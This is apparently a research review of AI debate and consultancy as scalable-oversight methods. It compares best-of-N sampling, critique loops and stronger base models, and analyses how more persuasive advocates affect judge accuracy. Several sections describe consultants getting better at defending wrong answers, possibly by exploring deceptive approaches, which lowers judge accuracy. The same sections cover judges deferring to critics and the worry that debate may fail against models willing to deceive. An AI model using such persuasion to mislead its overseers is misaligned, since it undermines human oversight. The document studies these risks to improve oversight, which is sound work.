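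The formula omits the calls that score arguments and critiques, as well as the spare drafts, which bring best-of-16 to 48 drafts. With spares, the loop would have 12 drafts, 12 rewrites and 8 critiques, assuming that critiques need no spares because they have no length filter. The formula therefore probably makes best-of-N look a little better than it should. But the loop is slower, because each stage has to wait for the one before, whereas best-of-N can generate all its drafts at once.

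Khan and colleagues conclude that the loop makes an advocate more persuasive than a single draft does, but less persuasive than best-of-N with the same number of calls. The results of individual matches fit this ranking less consistently.

| Advocate using critiques | Opponent, same base model | Calls | Won, GPT-4-Turbo judging | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
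| Claude 2.1, 2 critiques | Single draft | 4 v 1 | 54% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 critiques | Single draft | 18 v 1 | 50% | 51% | 54% |
| Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | Best-of-4 | 18 v 4 | 43% | 45% | 52% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 critiques | Best-of-4 | 18 v 4 | 43% | 44% | 47% |
| Claude 2.1, 4 arguments and 8 critiques | Best-of-8 | 16 v 8 | 49% | 53% | 56% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 4 arguments and 8 critiques | Best-of-8 | 16 v 8 | 43% | 46% | 50% |

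For GPT-4-Turbo, the evidence against the loop is strong. Sixteen critiques produced no detectable gain over a single draft when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Best-of-8 also beat the combined method with half the compute.

Claude 2.1 did gain from critiques, but whether the combined method (four arguments with eight critiques) ranks above best-of-16 for that model depends on the judge. The tournament never matched the two directly using the same base model, so comparing them at equal compute relies on ratings. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Claude 2.1 ranked fourth with best-of-16 and seventh with the combined method. With all three judges pooled, the combined method ranked sixth and best-of-16 seventh.

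Some of best-of-N's lead therefore probably comes from adapting to GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the preference model. Best-of-N is still the better method for an experimenter who wants the most persuasive advocate for a known judge. For an unfamiliar judge, the choice is closer than the headline result suggests.

### Is a useful critique harder to write than a good argument is to recognise?

That is how Khan and colleagues explain the loop's poor results. Saunders and colleagues tested something similar in 2022. They had a model choose the better of two answers in two ways. In one, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each answer, and people judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the first method picks better answers, the model can detect flaws that it can't explain.

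For summaries, the first method picked better answers, by about the same margin for small and large models. This supports the explanation. But the first method picked worse answers for addition problems and for RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages. RACE is in some ways the closest of the tested tasks to QuALITY, so the explanation can't be a general rule.

The debate tournament doesn't isolate the difficulty of writing good critiques either. Best-of-N picks arguments by how well they persuade a model of the judge, whereas the loop picks critiques by how helpful they look. With one argument and 16 critiques, the loop produces a single rewrite, and nothing checks whether that rewrite is persuasive. The loop could lose to best-of-N for that reason even if good critiques were easy to write.

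The tournament also lacks a control in which an advocate rewrites its draft without a critique. Saunders and colleagues included this control and found that rewriting with a critique did better only when they had selected the critique from several. Picking the best of eight rewrites made without critiques seemed to do better still, and they warned that critiques might not be worth the computation they require.

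### What later work adds

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared Self-Refine with asking the same model repeatedly and taking its most common answer, using the same number of generated tokens. It tested small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on math problems. Self-Refine scored lower in all six comparisons. At 7 billion parameters, it was 3.6 points behind on grade-school problems and 6.3 behind on competition problems.

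Asking the model to choose the best of its own eight answers was also worse than counting votes on those same answers, but at 7 billion parameters the gap was only one or two points, within the margin of error. At that size, choosing did little harm but rewriting was still harmful, much as in the debates. The weaker 3-billion-parameter model showed the reverse, scoring 52.0% on the competition problems with choosing and 58.7% with Self-Refine, which suggests that recognising a good answer also takes some ability.

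These results apply only partly to debate, because arguments can't be counted to find the most common one. Mirzaei adds that a mathematical answer is either right or wrong, so every revision risks replacing a right answer with a wrong one, while prose can improve in many small ways.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a weak critic can help a stronger model. A 14-billion-parameter model revised its answers after a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticised them. The stronger model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

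The gap widened with more attempts, but each attempt with a critique takes three calls. On the science questions, plain attempts did better with fewer calls. Eight of them included a right answer on 81.3% of the questions, compared with 77.3% for four attempts with critiques (12 calls). On IFEval, two attempts with critiques (six calls) reached 79.7%, while 16 plain attempts reached 77.8%. This fits Mirzaei's suggestion that criticism is worthwhile where an answer can be partly right.

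To test whether the quality of the critique mattered, Jin and colleagues took one that had turned a wrong answer right and reused it on all the model's answers to that question. They did the same with a critique that had turned a right answer wrong. With 16 attempts on the science questions, the model scored 92.4% with the good critiques, 87.4% with randomly chosen ones and 83.3% with the bad ones, just below the 83.8% it scored alone.

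Even with bad critiques, the model scored 88.0% on IFEval, far above its score alone, which suggests that much of the gain there came from having a second try. The experiment did not control for this. It also used the answer key to identify the good critiques, so it shows that critique quality matters but not how to recognise it in advance.

A critic can spot a flaw but give bad advice on how to fix it. In an example from *Critique-RL* (2025), a partly trained critic found the error in a solution but suggested such a poor fix that the rewrite was still wrong. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) therefore rewards a critic for critiques that lead to better rewrites, and reports better results across five tasks, including dialogue and summarisation.

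A debate experiment could use this idea without any training. One draft, seven critiques and a rewrite for each critique would take 15 calls, and the preference model could then choose among the rewrites. This would select critiques by their effect on the rewrite, which the original loop never measures.

Some versions of the loop let the critic decide when to stop. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that the critic then often accepts the first draft, so on most questions nothing is rewritten. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a related method that retries only when the model judges its answer wrong, and found that the smallest model judged all its answers correct and never retried. Khan and colleagues' loop always rewrites, which avoids this problem but also changes drafts that were already good. Anyone who adds a stopping rule should record how often the loop rewrites a draft.

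### Learning from examples

Khan and colleagues also tried to improve their advocates with few-shot prompting, putting transcripts of earlier debates into the prompt with the winner and loser labelled. Eight examples raised Claude 2.1's rating slightly, but 32 put it below that of the plain model, and best-of-8 did far better than either. The examples left out the stories, so they could show what a winning argument looked like but not how its author had found the evidence.

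They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo (trained it further) on 1,063 arguments by the winning side in the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. The model could take in only about 4,000 tokens, so they cut each story from roughly 7,000 tokens to 2,800, keeping the text around the quotations that the human debaters had used. This also left the model with much less searching to do for relevant passages.

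In tests on shorter magazine articles, the fine-tuned model was more persuasive than the original GPT-3.5-Turbo but less persuasive than an unmodified Claude 2.0.

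## Using a stronger base model instead

In the main tournament that Khan and colleagues ran, the base model was the strongest indicator of how persuasive an advocate would be.

Changing the base model also comes closest of the three methods to what researchers want to imitate, since future advocates will be new models rather than old ones given more drafts. But a new model differs from the old one in many ways at once, and only some of those differences help a judge find the truth.

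### What changes with the model

A stronger model may be better at finding evidence, drawing inferences from it and checking its opponent's claims, all of which give the judge better grounds for a decision. It may also just write better.

Khan and colleagues think reliable quoting is probably one reason for GPT-4-Turbo's higher rating. Most of its quotations were verified, and it invented fewer than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo did. They counted a quotation as invented if it ran to more than seven words and shared no phrases with the story. The Claude models quoted more often, but in shorter pieces. Best-of-N and critiques also increased the number of verified quotations for every base model.

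Knowledge matters more when there is no text to quote. Khan and colleagues also tried debates on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with nothing hidden from the judge. They had the impression that the advocates knew too little to argue persuasively and so didn't help the judge. More drafts from the same model probably wouldn't make up for that missing knowledge.

### How many drafts is a better model worth?

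Khan and colleagues report ratings, pooled over their three model judges, for the advocates whose debates they also showed to people. On a scale where a single draft from Claude 2.1 is rated 0, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 is rated 141, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 is rated 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 is rated −60.

GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo both had 16 drafts, so the 201 points between them come from the base model. By the Elo formula,

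GPT-4-Turbo's win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−201/400)) ≈ 76%.

A single draft from Claude 2.1 rates 60 points higher than the best of 16 from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which gives Claude a predicted win rate of 59%. Choosing the best of 16 drafts was therefore not enough for the weaker model to match the stronger model's first attempt.

The individual matches complicate this lesson.

| Match | Won by the first advocate, GPT-4-Turbo judging | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging |
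|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, single draft, against GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | 58% | 50% | 47% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, single draft, against Claude 2.1, single draft | 58% | 61% | 58% |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4, against Claude 2.1, single draft | 60% | 59% | 55% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16, against Claude 2.1, best-of-16 | 54% | 57% | 55% |

When GPT-4-Turbo judged, a single draft from Claude 2.1 beat the best of 16 from GPT-3.5-Turbo about as often as their ratings predict. The two advocates did almost equally well with the other two judges. The ratings are fitted to all of an advocate's matches at once, so they don't necessarily predict the result of a particular match.

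Using four drafts from Claude 2.1 instead of one improved its results about as much as replacing it with GPT-4-Turbo would have. With 16 drafts, Claude 2.1 ranked above GPT-4-Turbo with a single draft under all three judges.

The two cases differ mainly in the size of the gap between the models. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, GPT-3.5-Turbo's best-of-16 version beat its single-draft version 77% of the time, a gain of about 214 points, but still trailed Claude 2.1's single draft by about 54. Together these figures put GPT-3.5-Turbo's single draft roughly 268 points behind Claude 2.1's, and sampling closed four-fifths of that gap. GPT-4-Turbo's single draft was only about 57 points ahead of Claude 2.1's. Adding up separate matches is crude, but it suggests that 16 drafts can stand in for a small step between models but not a large one. The models that oversight researchers worry about may be several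 large steps away.

### Do stronger advocates make judges more accurate?

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests this question on nine tasks. In three, the advocates have a text that the judge can't see: QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set BoolQ, and a version of GPQA in which the text is an article explaining the answer. Another five, in which nothing is hidden from the judge, cover general knowledge, common misconceptions, mathematics, formal logic and the ordinary version of GPQA. The ninth uses college-level questions with images, which the judge can also see.

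The five advocates were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4. Each wrote a single opening argument, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged. On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, advocates with higher ratings led to higher judge accuracy. On tasks where the judge could see everything, ratings and judge accuracy varied less between advocates, with no clear trend. Every advocate had a truth advantage, but it didn't grow with persuasiveness as clearly as in Khan and colleagues' debates. Kenton and colleagues describe the overall effect on accuracy as relatively small and suspect that the earlier finding may not carry over well from QuALITY to other tasks.

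Differences in set-up could explain part of this. Khan and colleagues used the most tempting wrong answer, while Kenton and colleagues picked one at random, which probably left some questions too easy for the advocates to matter. Kenton and colleagues also estimated their ratings from 512 cross-play pairings, whereas Khan and colleagues' tournament had more than 23,000 debates and could detect much smaller differences.

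Only one comparison among the five advocates keeps the base model fixed. Adding best-of-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro raised its rating but did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy. This is weak evidence that an advocate's rating can improve without helping the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro read the four drafts together and picked the most persuasive, which differs from Khan and colleagues' version of best-of-N.

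In 2024, another group of researchers found no benefit from stronger advocates in mathematics debates. They generated 100 wrong answers to grade-school problems, each with a worked solution. Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then argued for the right or wrong answer in a single turn. More persuasive advocates didn't make the four judges more accurate. Debate did only slightly better than consultancy, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

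The ratings in these debates also depended on whether the judge and advocate were related. The GPT-3.5-Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5-Turbo advocate, even though much stronger models were competing. Llama 2 7B sided most often with Llama 2 13B. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar sign in their ratings, where Gemini judges placed GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. Best-of-N on a single base model avoids this problem because every version of the advocate comes from the same family.

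*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* uses ratings differently. It treats debate as a contest between the judge and the advocates, which the judge wins by picking the right answer and the advocates win if the judge is wrong. An advocate's rating therefore measures how often judges go wrong when it debates, not how persuasive it is. For general capability, the paper uses scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. On TruthfulQA, the question set about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable advocates didn't change how often the judge was right. The paper reports similar behaviour on QuALITY, which is hard to reconcile with the rise that Khan and colleagues found there.

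The paper interprets the flat line as promising because it suggests that a good judge could cope with very persuasive advocates. The same result is less encouraging for the idea that debate improves as the advocates improve.

The same paper estimates how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in Chatbot Arena rating, at which the Elo formula predicts that people prefer the stronger model 91% of the time. The estimate allows for oversight in stages, where each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, and uses the number of stages most likely to succeed. Debate succeeds 51.7% of the time, and a game of planting and detecting flaws in code succeeds 10.0% of the time. Most of this difference arises because a judge that picks sides at random succeeds 50% of the time in debate and almost never in the code game. The success rates are lower still when the overseen model is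 even stronger.

### Five pairs of models with nothing hidden

These experiments vary the advocate across a fixed set of judges. Elasky and colleagues instead paired each advocate with a weaker judge from the same developer. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must work out an abstract rule and produce the exact grid it implies. The proposer and the critic were copies of the stronger model, and the judge labeled the proposed solution right or wrong.

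They score the labels by macro-F1. For the label "right", F1 is

2 × correct uses / (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed cases),

and macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for the label "wrong". The measure penalises a judge that approves everything. If 60.8% of solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 37.8%, because its score for the label "wrong" is zero.

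| Advocate and judge | Problems | Solved alone | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) | Judge checked the solution, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
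| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that gained, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic gave the judges something concrete to look at, such as an input on which the program fails.

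Elasky and colleagues argue that debate needs both a critic more accurate than the judge is alone and a judge that checks the critic's objections. In the two pairs that didn't gain, the critic was no better than the judge, within the margin of error, and the judges did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairs, so that difference can't explain why only three gained.

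A rerun with a different judge supports the condition about accuracy. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller Qwen as judge of the same transcripts, macro-F1 rose from 69.2% to 80.5% in consultancy but only from 83.3% to 83.7% in debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank to about 3 points because the new judge could already do most of what the critic had done for the smaller one.

The first Qwen pair's gain also depended on the judge's prompt, which told the judge to distrust the advocate's defence of its own solution and to trace an example through the code. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved by about 8 points and debate by about 1, and the gain fell to 7.3 points. Half of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that weakened consultancy, so the paper gives the range of gains as 7 to 16 points.

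The judges may have checked the critic less than the table suggests, because the checking rates come only from verdicts that turned out to be right. In the three pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's own, which would also happen if the judge just adopted the critic's opinion. In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added more direct evidence to *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. They conclude that the judges are probably rubber-stamping the critic's opinion much of the time. Part of the drop must come from the questions, since those the critic gets wrong are likely to be harder for the judge too.

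The update also adds competition mathematics and reports gains for debate over consultancy in five of eight pairings. Debate looks less favourable when the baseline is the judge reading the solution alone.

| Pair, on mathematics | Consultancy | Debate | Solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 53.5% | 69.0% | 64.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68.2% | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 54.1% | 57.5% | 62.5% |

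For the gpt-oss pair, debate merely undid the harm from the consultant's speeches. Only the larger Qwen pair did better with a debate than with the solution alone. The speeches after the critic's opening statement also contributed little. On code and puzzles, removing them barely changed the verdicts for the three pairs that gained.

A reader of the update objected that macro-F1 might overstate the benefit of debate, because it rewards balanced labels and consultancy makes judges more likely to approve. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy, which rose on code by 10.8 points for the Gemini pair, 10.9 for Claude and 7.6 for Qwen, and did not detectably change for the two pairs that hadn't gained on code. The reader also objected, in a point that is harder to answer, that a critic that is free to agree isn't an opponent, so the experiment may be testing a well-organised grader instead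 of the adversarial debate that oversight is supposed to survive. Elasky and colleagues accept that the set-up isn't adversarial and leave the adversarial version for later work.

Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they have only five pairs. The same two pairs failed both conditions, so the data can't show which condition matters more. The three pairs that gained were also the most capable, and two of them worked on a different kind of problem from the rest.

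### One strong advocate, many judges

Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the advocate throughout and varied the judge. This shows how much an advocate's effect depends on the judge, but it can't show what a stronger advocate would add. On each topic, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), judges chose between two statements before and after a three-round debate.

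| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Consultancy didn't improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The people who read debates started about ten points lower than those who heard a consultant, so debate looks somewhat better if you compare the changes in accuracy than if you compare the final scores, which are nine points apart.

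Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and advocate is moderate. They say Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the advocate to learn from it, and small open models may be too weak to follow the arguments. Kenton and colleagues' results on tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge fit this reading fairly well. Gemma 7B did better alone than with a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. GPT-3.5, which falls between them in ability, gained from debate.

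People fit this pattern less neatly, since they gained the most even though their gap with Claude Opus 4.5 is presumably the largest. This is probably because a single scale of capability combines knowledge of a topic with the ability to weigh arguments about it. People knew almost nothing about these topics but could weigh the arguments, while Gemma 3 4B started with more correct answers and then lost them. Carro and colleagues offer a related explanation, that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks and least when it has to overturn what the judge already believes.

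### What the judge needs from an advocate

In Elasky and colleagues' debates, a stronger model is useful because of its discernment, meaning that it can tell a right solution from a wrong one better than the judge can. They point out that this doesn't carry over directly to debates with assigned sides, because an advocate who must defend a given answer can't use its discernment to choose one. The ability that probably matters there is finding evidence that settles the question and that the judge can check for itself, such as a quotation showing who is speaking. If two advocates are equally good at this, the one with the right answer still has an advantage, because there is usually more such evidence for it to find.

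An Elo rating measures this ability only in part. It rises just as much when an advocate gets better at defending wrong answers, and it also reflects the judge's bias toward its own family of models and its willingness to defer. Kenton and colleagues found clear deference when they let the consultant choose its own answer, with judges about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. In debates where one advocate had chosen its answer and the other had to oppose it, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a right one.

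On QuALITY, the rating is a better guide to accuracy than usual, because the judge can't see the story and any advocate that searches it well can give the judge useful evidence. There is much less reason to expect ratings and accuracy to rise together when the judge can see the whole problem.

An experimenter who swaps in a stronger base model should separately measure its discernment (how well it tells right answers from wrong ones) on a sample of questions with known answers. The experimenter can have the advocate and the judge each label the same proposed answers as right or wrong, without any debate, and compare their scores. If the new model is more persuasive but no better than the judge at labeling answers, a higher win rate is little reason to expect more accurate verdicts.

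## Reading the effect on judge accuracy in debate and in consultancy

An advocate's win rate combines how often it wins when arguing for the right answer with how often it wins when arguing for a wrong one. Judge accuracy depends on the difference between these two rates, so an experimenter has to measure them separately to find out whether more persuasive advocates help the judge.

### Two ratings for each advocate

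Khan and colleagues fitted each advocate's separate ratings for right and wrong answers to 80 win rates, two from each of the 40 pairings in their tournament. Call the right-side rating R and the wrong-side rating W. When advocate 1 defends the right answer against advocate 2,

judge's accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((W2 − R1)/400)).

In self-play, both ratings belong to the same advocate, and R − W is its truth advantage, T. The formula becomes

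judge's accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−T/400)).

With no truth advantage, accuracy is 50%, and an advantage of 200 points gives 76%.

The overall rating is roughly the average of R and W, while accuracy depends only on the gap between them. So the same gain in persuasiveness can raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged, as these invented ratings show.

| Advocate | Right-side rating | Wrong-side rating | Truth advantage | Predicted accuracy |
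|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 100 | −100 | 200 | 76% |
| Both sides gain equally | 200 | 0 | 200 | 76% |
| The right side gains more | 250 | −50 | 300 | 85% |
| The wrong side gains more | 150 | 50 | 100 | 64% |

All three optimised advocates have an average rating of 100. Only an experiment can show which of them a real method produces. The formula also treats all questions as equally hard, which is a good reason to measure self-play accuracy directly instead of predicting it.

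### What accuracy means in consultancy

Let a be how often the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is right, and b how often when it is wrong. The judge is correct when it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so if the consultant defends each equally often,

win rate = (a + b) / 2

accuracy = (a + (1 − b)) / 2.

Suppose a consultant wins 80% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 40% when arguing for the wrong one. Its win rate is 60% and the judge's accuracy is 70%. After optimisation, it wins 88% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 64% when arguing for the wrong one. Its win rate rises to 76%, but the judge's accuracy falls to 62%. Accuracy falls because the consultant improved more at defending wrong answers, where it had more room to improve, than at defending right ones.

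Some of this fall is unavoidable. Because a can't exceed 100%, accuracy can't exceed 150% minus the win rate. At a win rate of 80%, the judge can be right at most 70% of the time, and at 100% it is right exactly half the time. A sufficiently persuasive consultant must therefore bring accuracy down to chance, but it is an open question whether accuracy falls sooner than this limit requires. Debate has no such limit, because the average win rate in self-play is always 50%.

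### Opposite slopes

Khan and colleagues used smaller preliminary tournaments to seed their 20 advocates. They stopped the main tournament after four rounds instead of the planned five, because the ratings already seemed representative and a fifth round would have been a poor use of their budget. Ratings from TrueSkill, another rating system, had a correlation of 0.99 with theirs.

In the separate self-play debates, judge accuracy rose with the advocate's overall rating, and the correlation was strong when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo also tended to judge more accurately as the rating rose, but GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge at every level of persuasiveness.

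Khan and colleagues then used best-of-N and critiques to make consultants more persuasive, again with GPT-4-Turbo judging. This time consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more, and the judge's accuracy fell. They suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for right answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, so the wrong side had more room to improve. Optimisation may also have let the models explore deceptive approaches.

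The same methods for making advocates more persuasive raised the judge's accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy, where there is no opponent. This is probably because the opponent in a debate also improves, and so can give a better reply to a cleverly chosen quotation for the wrong answer. In consultancy, a judge that hasn't improved has to work out the reply alone.

Human judges' mistakes fit this explanation. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. When a consultant produces no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is withholding it. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), consultancy can induce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily.

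An opponent protects the judge only if it is about as persuasive as the advocate it faces. Suppose two advocates each have a truth advantage of 200 points, but one is rated 200 points higher overall. When the weaker one defends the right answer, its right-side rating equals the stronger one's wrong-side rating, so the judge does no better than chance. The upward slope in judge accuracy comes from self-play, where both sides improve together, so it doesn't show that a judge is safe when only the dishonest side improves.

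### Accuracy with and without help

The headline results all use GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 as the advocate.

| Judge | No advocates | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model judge was 48% accurate without help and 92.5% accurate when it read the story. Debate raised its accuracy to 76%, closing 63% of that gap, while consultancy closed 13%. The self-play formula converts 76% accuracy to a truth advantage of about 200 points, and the human judges' 88% to about 350.

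The debates and consultancies in the table used only 47 questions. People's 60% accuracy without help comes from a separate set of 24, because someone who has already seen a question can't judge it fresh under another protocol. The gain from 60% to 88% could therefore partly reflect easier questions. The comparison of debate with consultancy is more reliable, since people judged the same 47 questions under both. Khan and colleagues repeated that comparison on 400 questions with model judges, and debate again beat consultancy with every judge.

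*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast when people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies.

None of these comparisons tests the slopes, because they don't vary how persuasive the advocates are.

### The check with weaker advocates

In January 2024, Khan and colleagues tested weaker advocates with human judges, collecting 519 judgements on 32 questions. The advocates were Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, which model judges had rated 62 and 201 points, respectively, below the advocate in the main test.

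People found both weak models much less persuasive as consultants, as shown by a smaller difference between the judge's accuracy with right consultants and with wrong ones. This difference equals a + b − 1 in the notation above, so it grows with the win rate. People were also less accurate when these models debated, as the upward slope predicts.

The 32 questions differed from the 47 in the main test, so harder questions might explain the lower accuracy with weaker advocates. Earlier trials make this less likely. During development, the researchers ran several rounds with GPT-4 advocates, each on new questions, and people's accuracy in debates without judge interaction stayed between 86% and 92%. Accuracy was lower with both weak models than in any of those rounds.

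But the same trials cast some doubt on the idea that persuasiveness added at inference time is what helps people. The first trial used an earlier GPT-4 model with no best-of-N and no critiques, and accuracy was already within that range. The main test, with best-of-16 on GPT-4-Turbo, reached 88%. Prompts, models and questions all changed between the two, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation. Still, the visible drop coincided with a change of base model, and no human trial varied only the amount of optimisation while keeping the base model and questions fixed.

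Human judges also got very similar results with the two weak advocates, even though model judges had rated them 139 points apart. Khan and colleagues conclude that different things probably persuade people and models. With human judges, the evidence covers only two levels of persuasiveness, high and low, so it can't show a steady rise between them.

Kenton and colleagues also point out that, with model judges, Khan and colleagues don't directly report how N affects accuracy in debate. Readers have to infer the effect from the findings that ratings rise with N and accuracy rises with ratings, and the second relationship may weaken among the strongest advocates.

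### How solid is the downward slope?

When Khan and colleagues fitted their line for consultancy, they included a point they hadn't observed, at 50% accuracy and a 100% win rate. The point is correct by arithmetic, since a judge who always agrees with the consultant is right half the time. But it sits at the far end of the plot, where a single point has a lot of influence on the slope. If three consultants had win rates of 65%, 70% and 75% and all left the judge at 55% accuracy, a line fitted to those results would be flat. With the extra point included, the line would fall by about 1.5 points of accuracy for every ten points of win rate.

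That point isn't the only evidence of a fall in accuracy, because accuracy also declined as N increased. The researchers drew a line only where the p-value was below 0.05, but they don't state whether the test included the added point. Anyone repeating the experiment should fit the observed consultants alone and show the arithmetic limit separately.

The slope also depends on how often the consultant defends a wrong answer, which is half the time under forced assignment. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant defend its own choice on tasks with a text hidden from the judge, that choice was right 88% of the time. The invented consultant above won 80% of the time when right and 40% when wrong, and optimisation raised these rates to 88% and 64%. That lowered the judge's accuracy under forced assignment, but if the consultant instead chose its own answer and was right 88% of the time,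 accuracy would rise from about 78% (0.88 × 80% + 0.12 × 60%) to about 82% (0.88 × 88% + 0.12 × 36%).

The harm remains, because the judge now catches 36% of the consultant's wrong answers, down from 60%. Overall accuracy hides this drop when most of the consultant's answers are right. In practice the judge may do even worse, since the questions a consultant gets wrong tend to be the hard ones.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, describe an extreme case, a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right side of school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score very well on judge accuracy while providing no oversight. They argue that judge accuracy is therefore the wrong measure, and propose scoring a protocol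 by how much better an advocate does when defending the truth than when defending a falsehood.

That is a strong objection to accuracy when consultants choose their own answers, but a weaker one in forced consultancy. If plain win rates replace the paper's log or squared-error scores, the proposed measure for a consultant is a − b, and accuracy under equal assignment is ½ + (a − b)/2. The fall in accuracy from 70% to 62% in the worked case is therefore equivalent to a fall in the reward for being right from 40 points to 24. The same relation holds for debate in self-play, so both measures rank the two protocols identically. Forced consultancy doesn't closely resemble how people would use an adviser, but it does show whether consultants are still more likely to win approval when they argue for the correct answer.

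Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also tested the slopes, using 100 school mathematics problems, five advocates and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. More persuasive advocates had a larger advantage from telling the truth in all four versions of debate. Consultancy showed no significant trend, with two positive slopes and two negative ones. Neither result is strong confirmation. In simultaneous debate between identical advocates, part of the upward slope is built in, because persuasiveness and the advantage from telling the truth are both calculated from the judge's probability for the right answer, and the paper's weighting makes them tend to rise together.

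Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also tested a third protocol, in which the judge reads a single one-sided argument and asks no questions. Surprisingly, the advantage of truth grew with persuasiveness here too, which suggests that removing the opponent isn't always enough to reverse the slope. They attribute the reversal in consultancy to the exchange of questions, which they think makes the judge easier to manipulate. Khan and colleagues found the opposite on QuALITY, where more rounds of questions made consultants less persuasive and judges more accurate. The prompts may explain some of the disagreement, because the mathematics consultants were told, in a prompt of their own, that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct.

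### How far does the upward slope extend?

Honesty training encourages advocates for the wrong answer to concede, which inflates judge accuracy, but a constant rate of concessions wouldn't make accuracy rise or fall with persuasiveness. Best-of-N should make concessions rarer, since the preference model will rarely prefer a draft that concedes. This strengthens the wrong side, so it could help explain why accuracy falls in consultancy, but it works against the rise in debate. Differences between base models are harder to dismiss. If the more capable models were also more reluctant to argue for falsehoods, their truth advantage would be larger even if truth were no easier to defend.

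A model trained to follow instructions but not to be honest would make a better test, though the researchers had no access to one. They tried GPT-4-Base, but it was very bad at following the debate instructions. They acknowledge that debate may not work with models that are willing to deceive.

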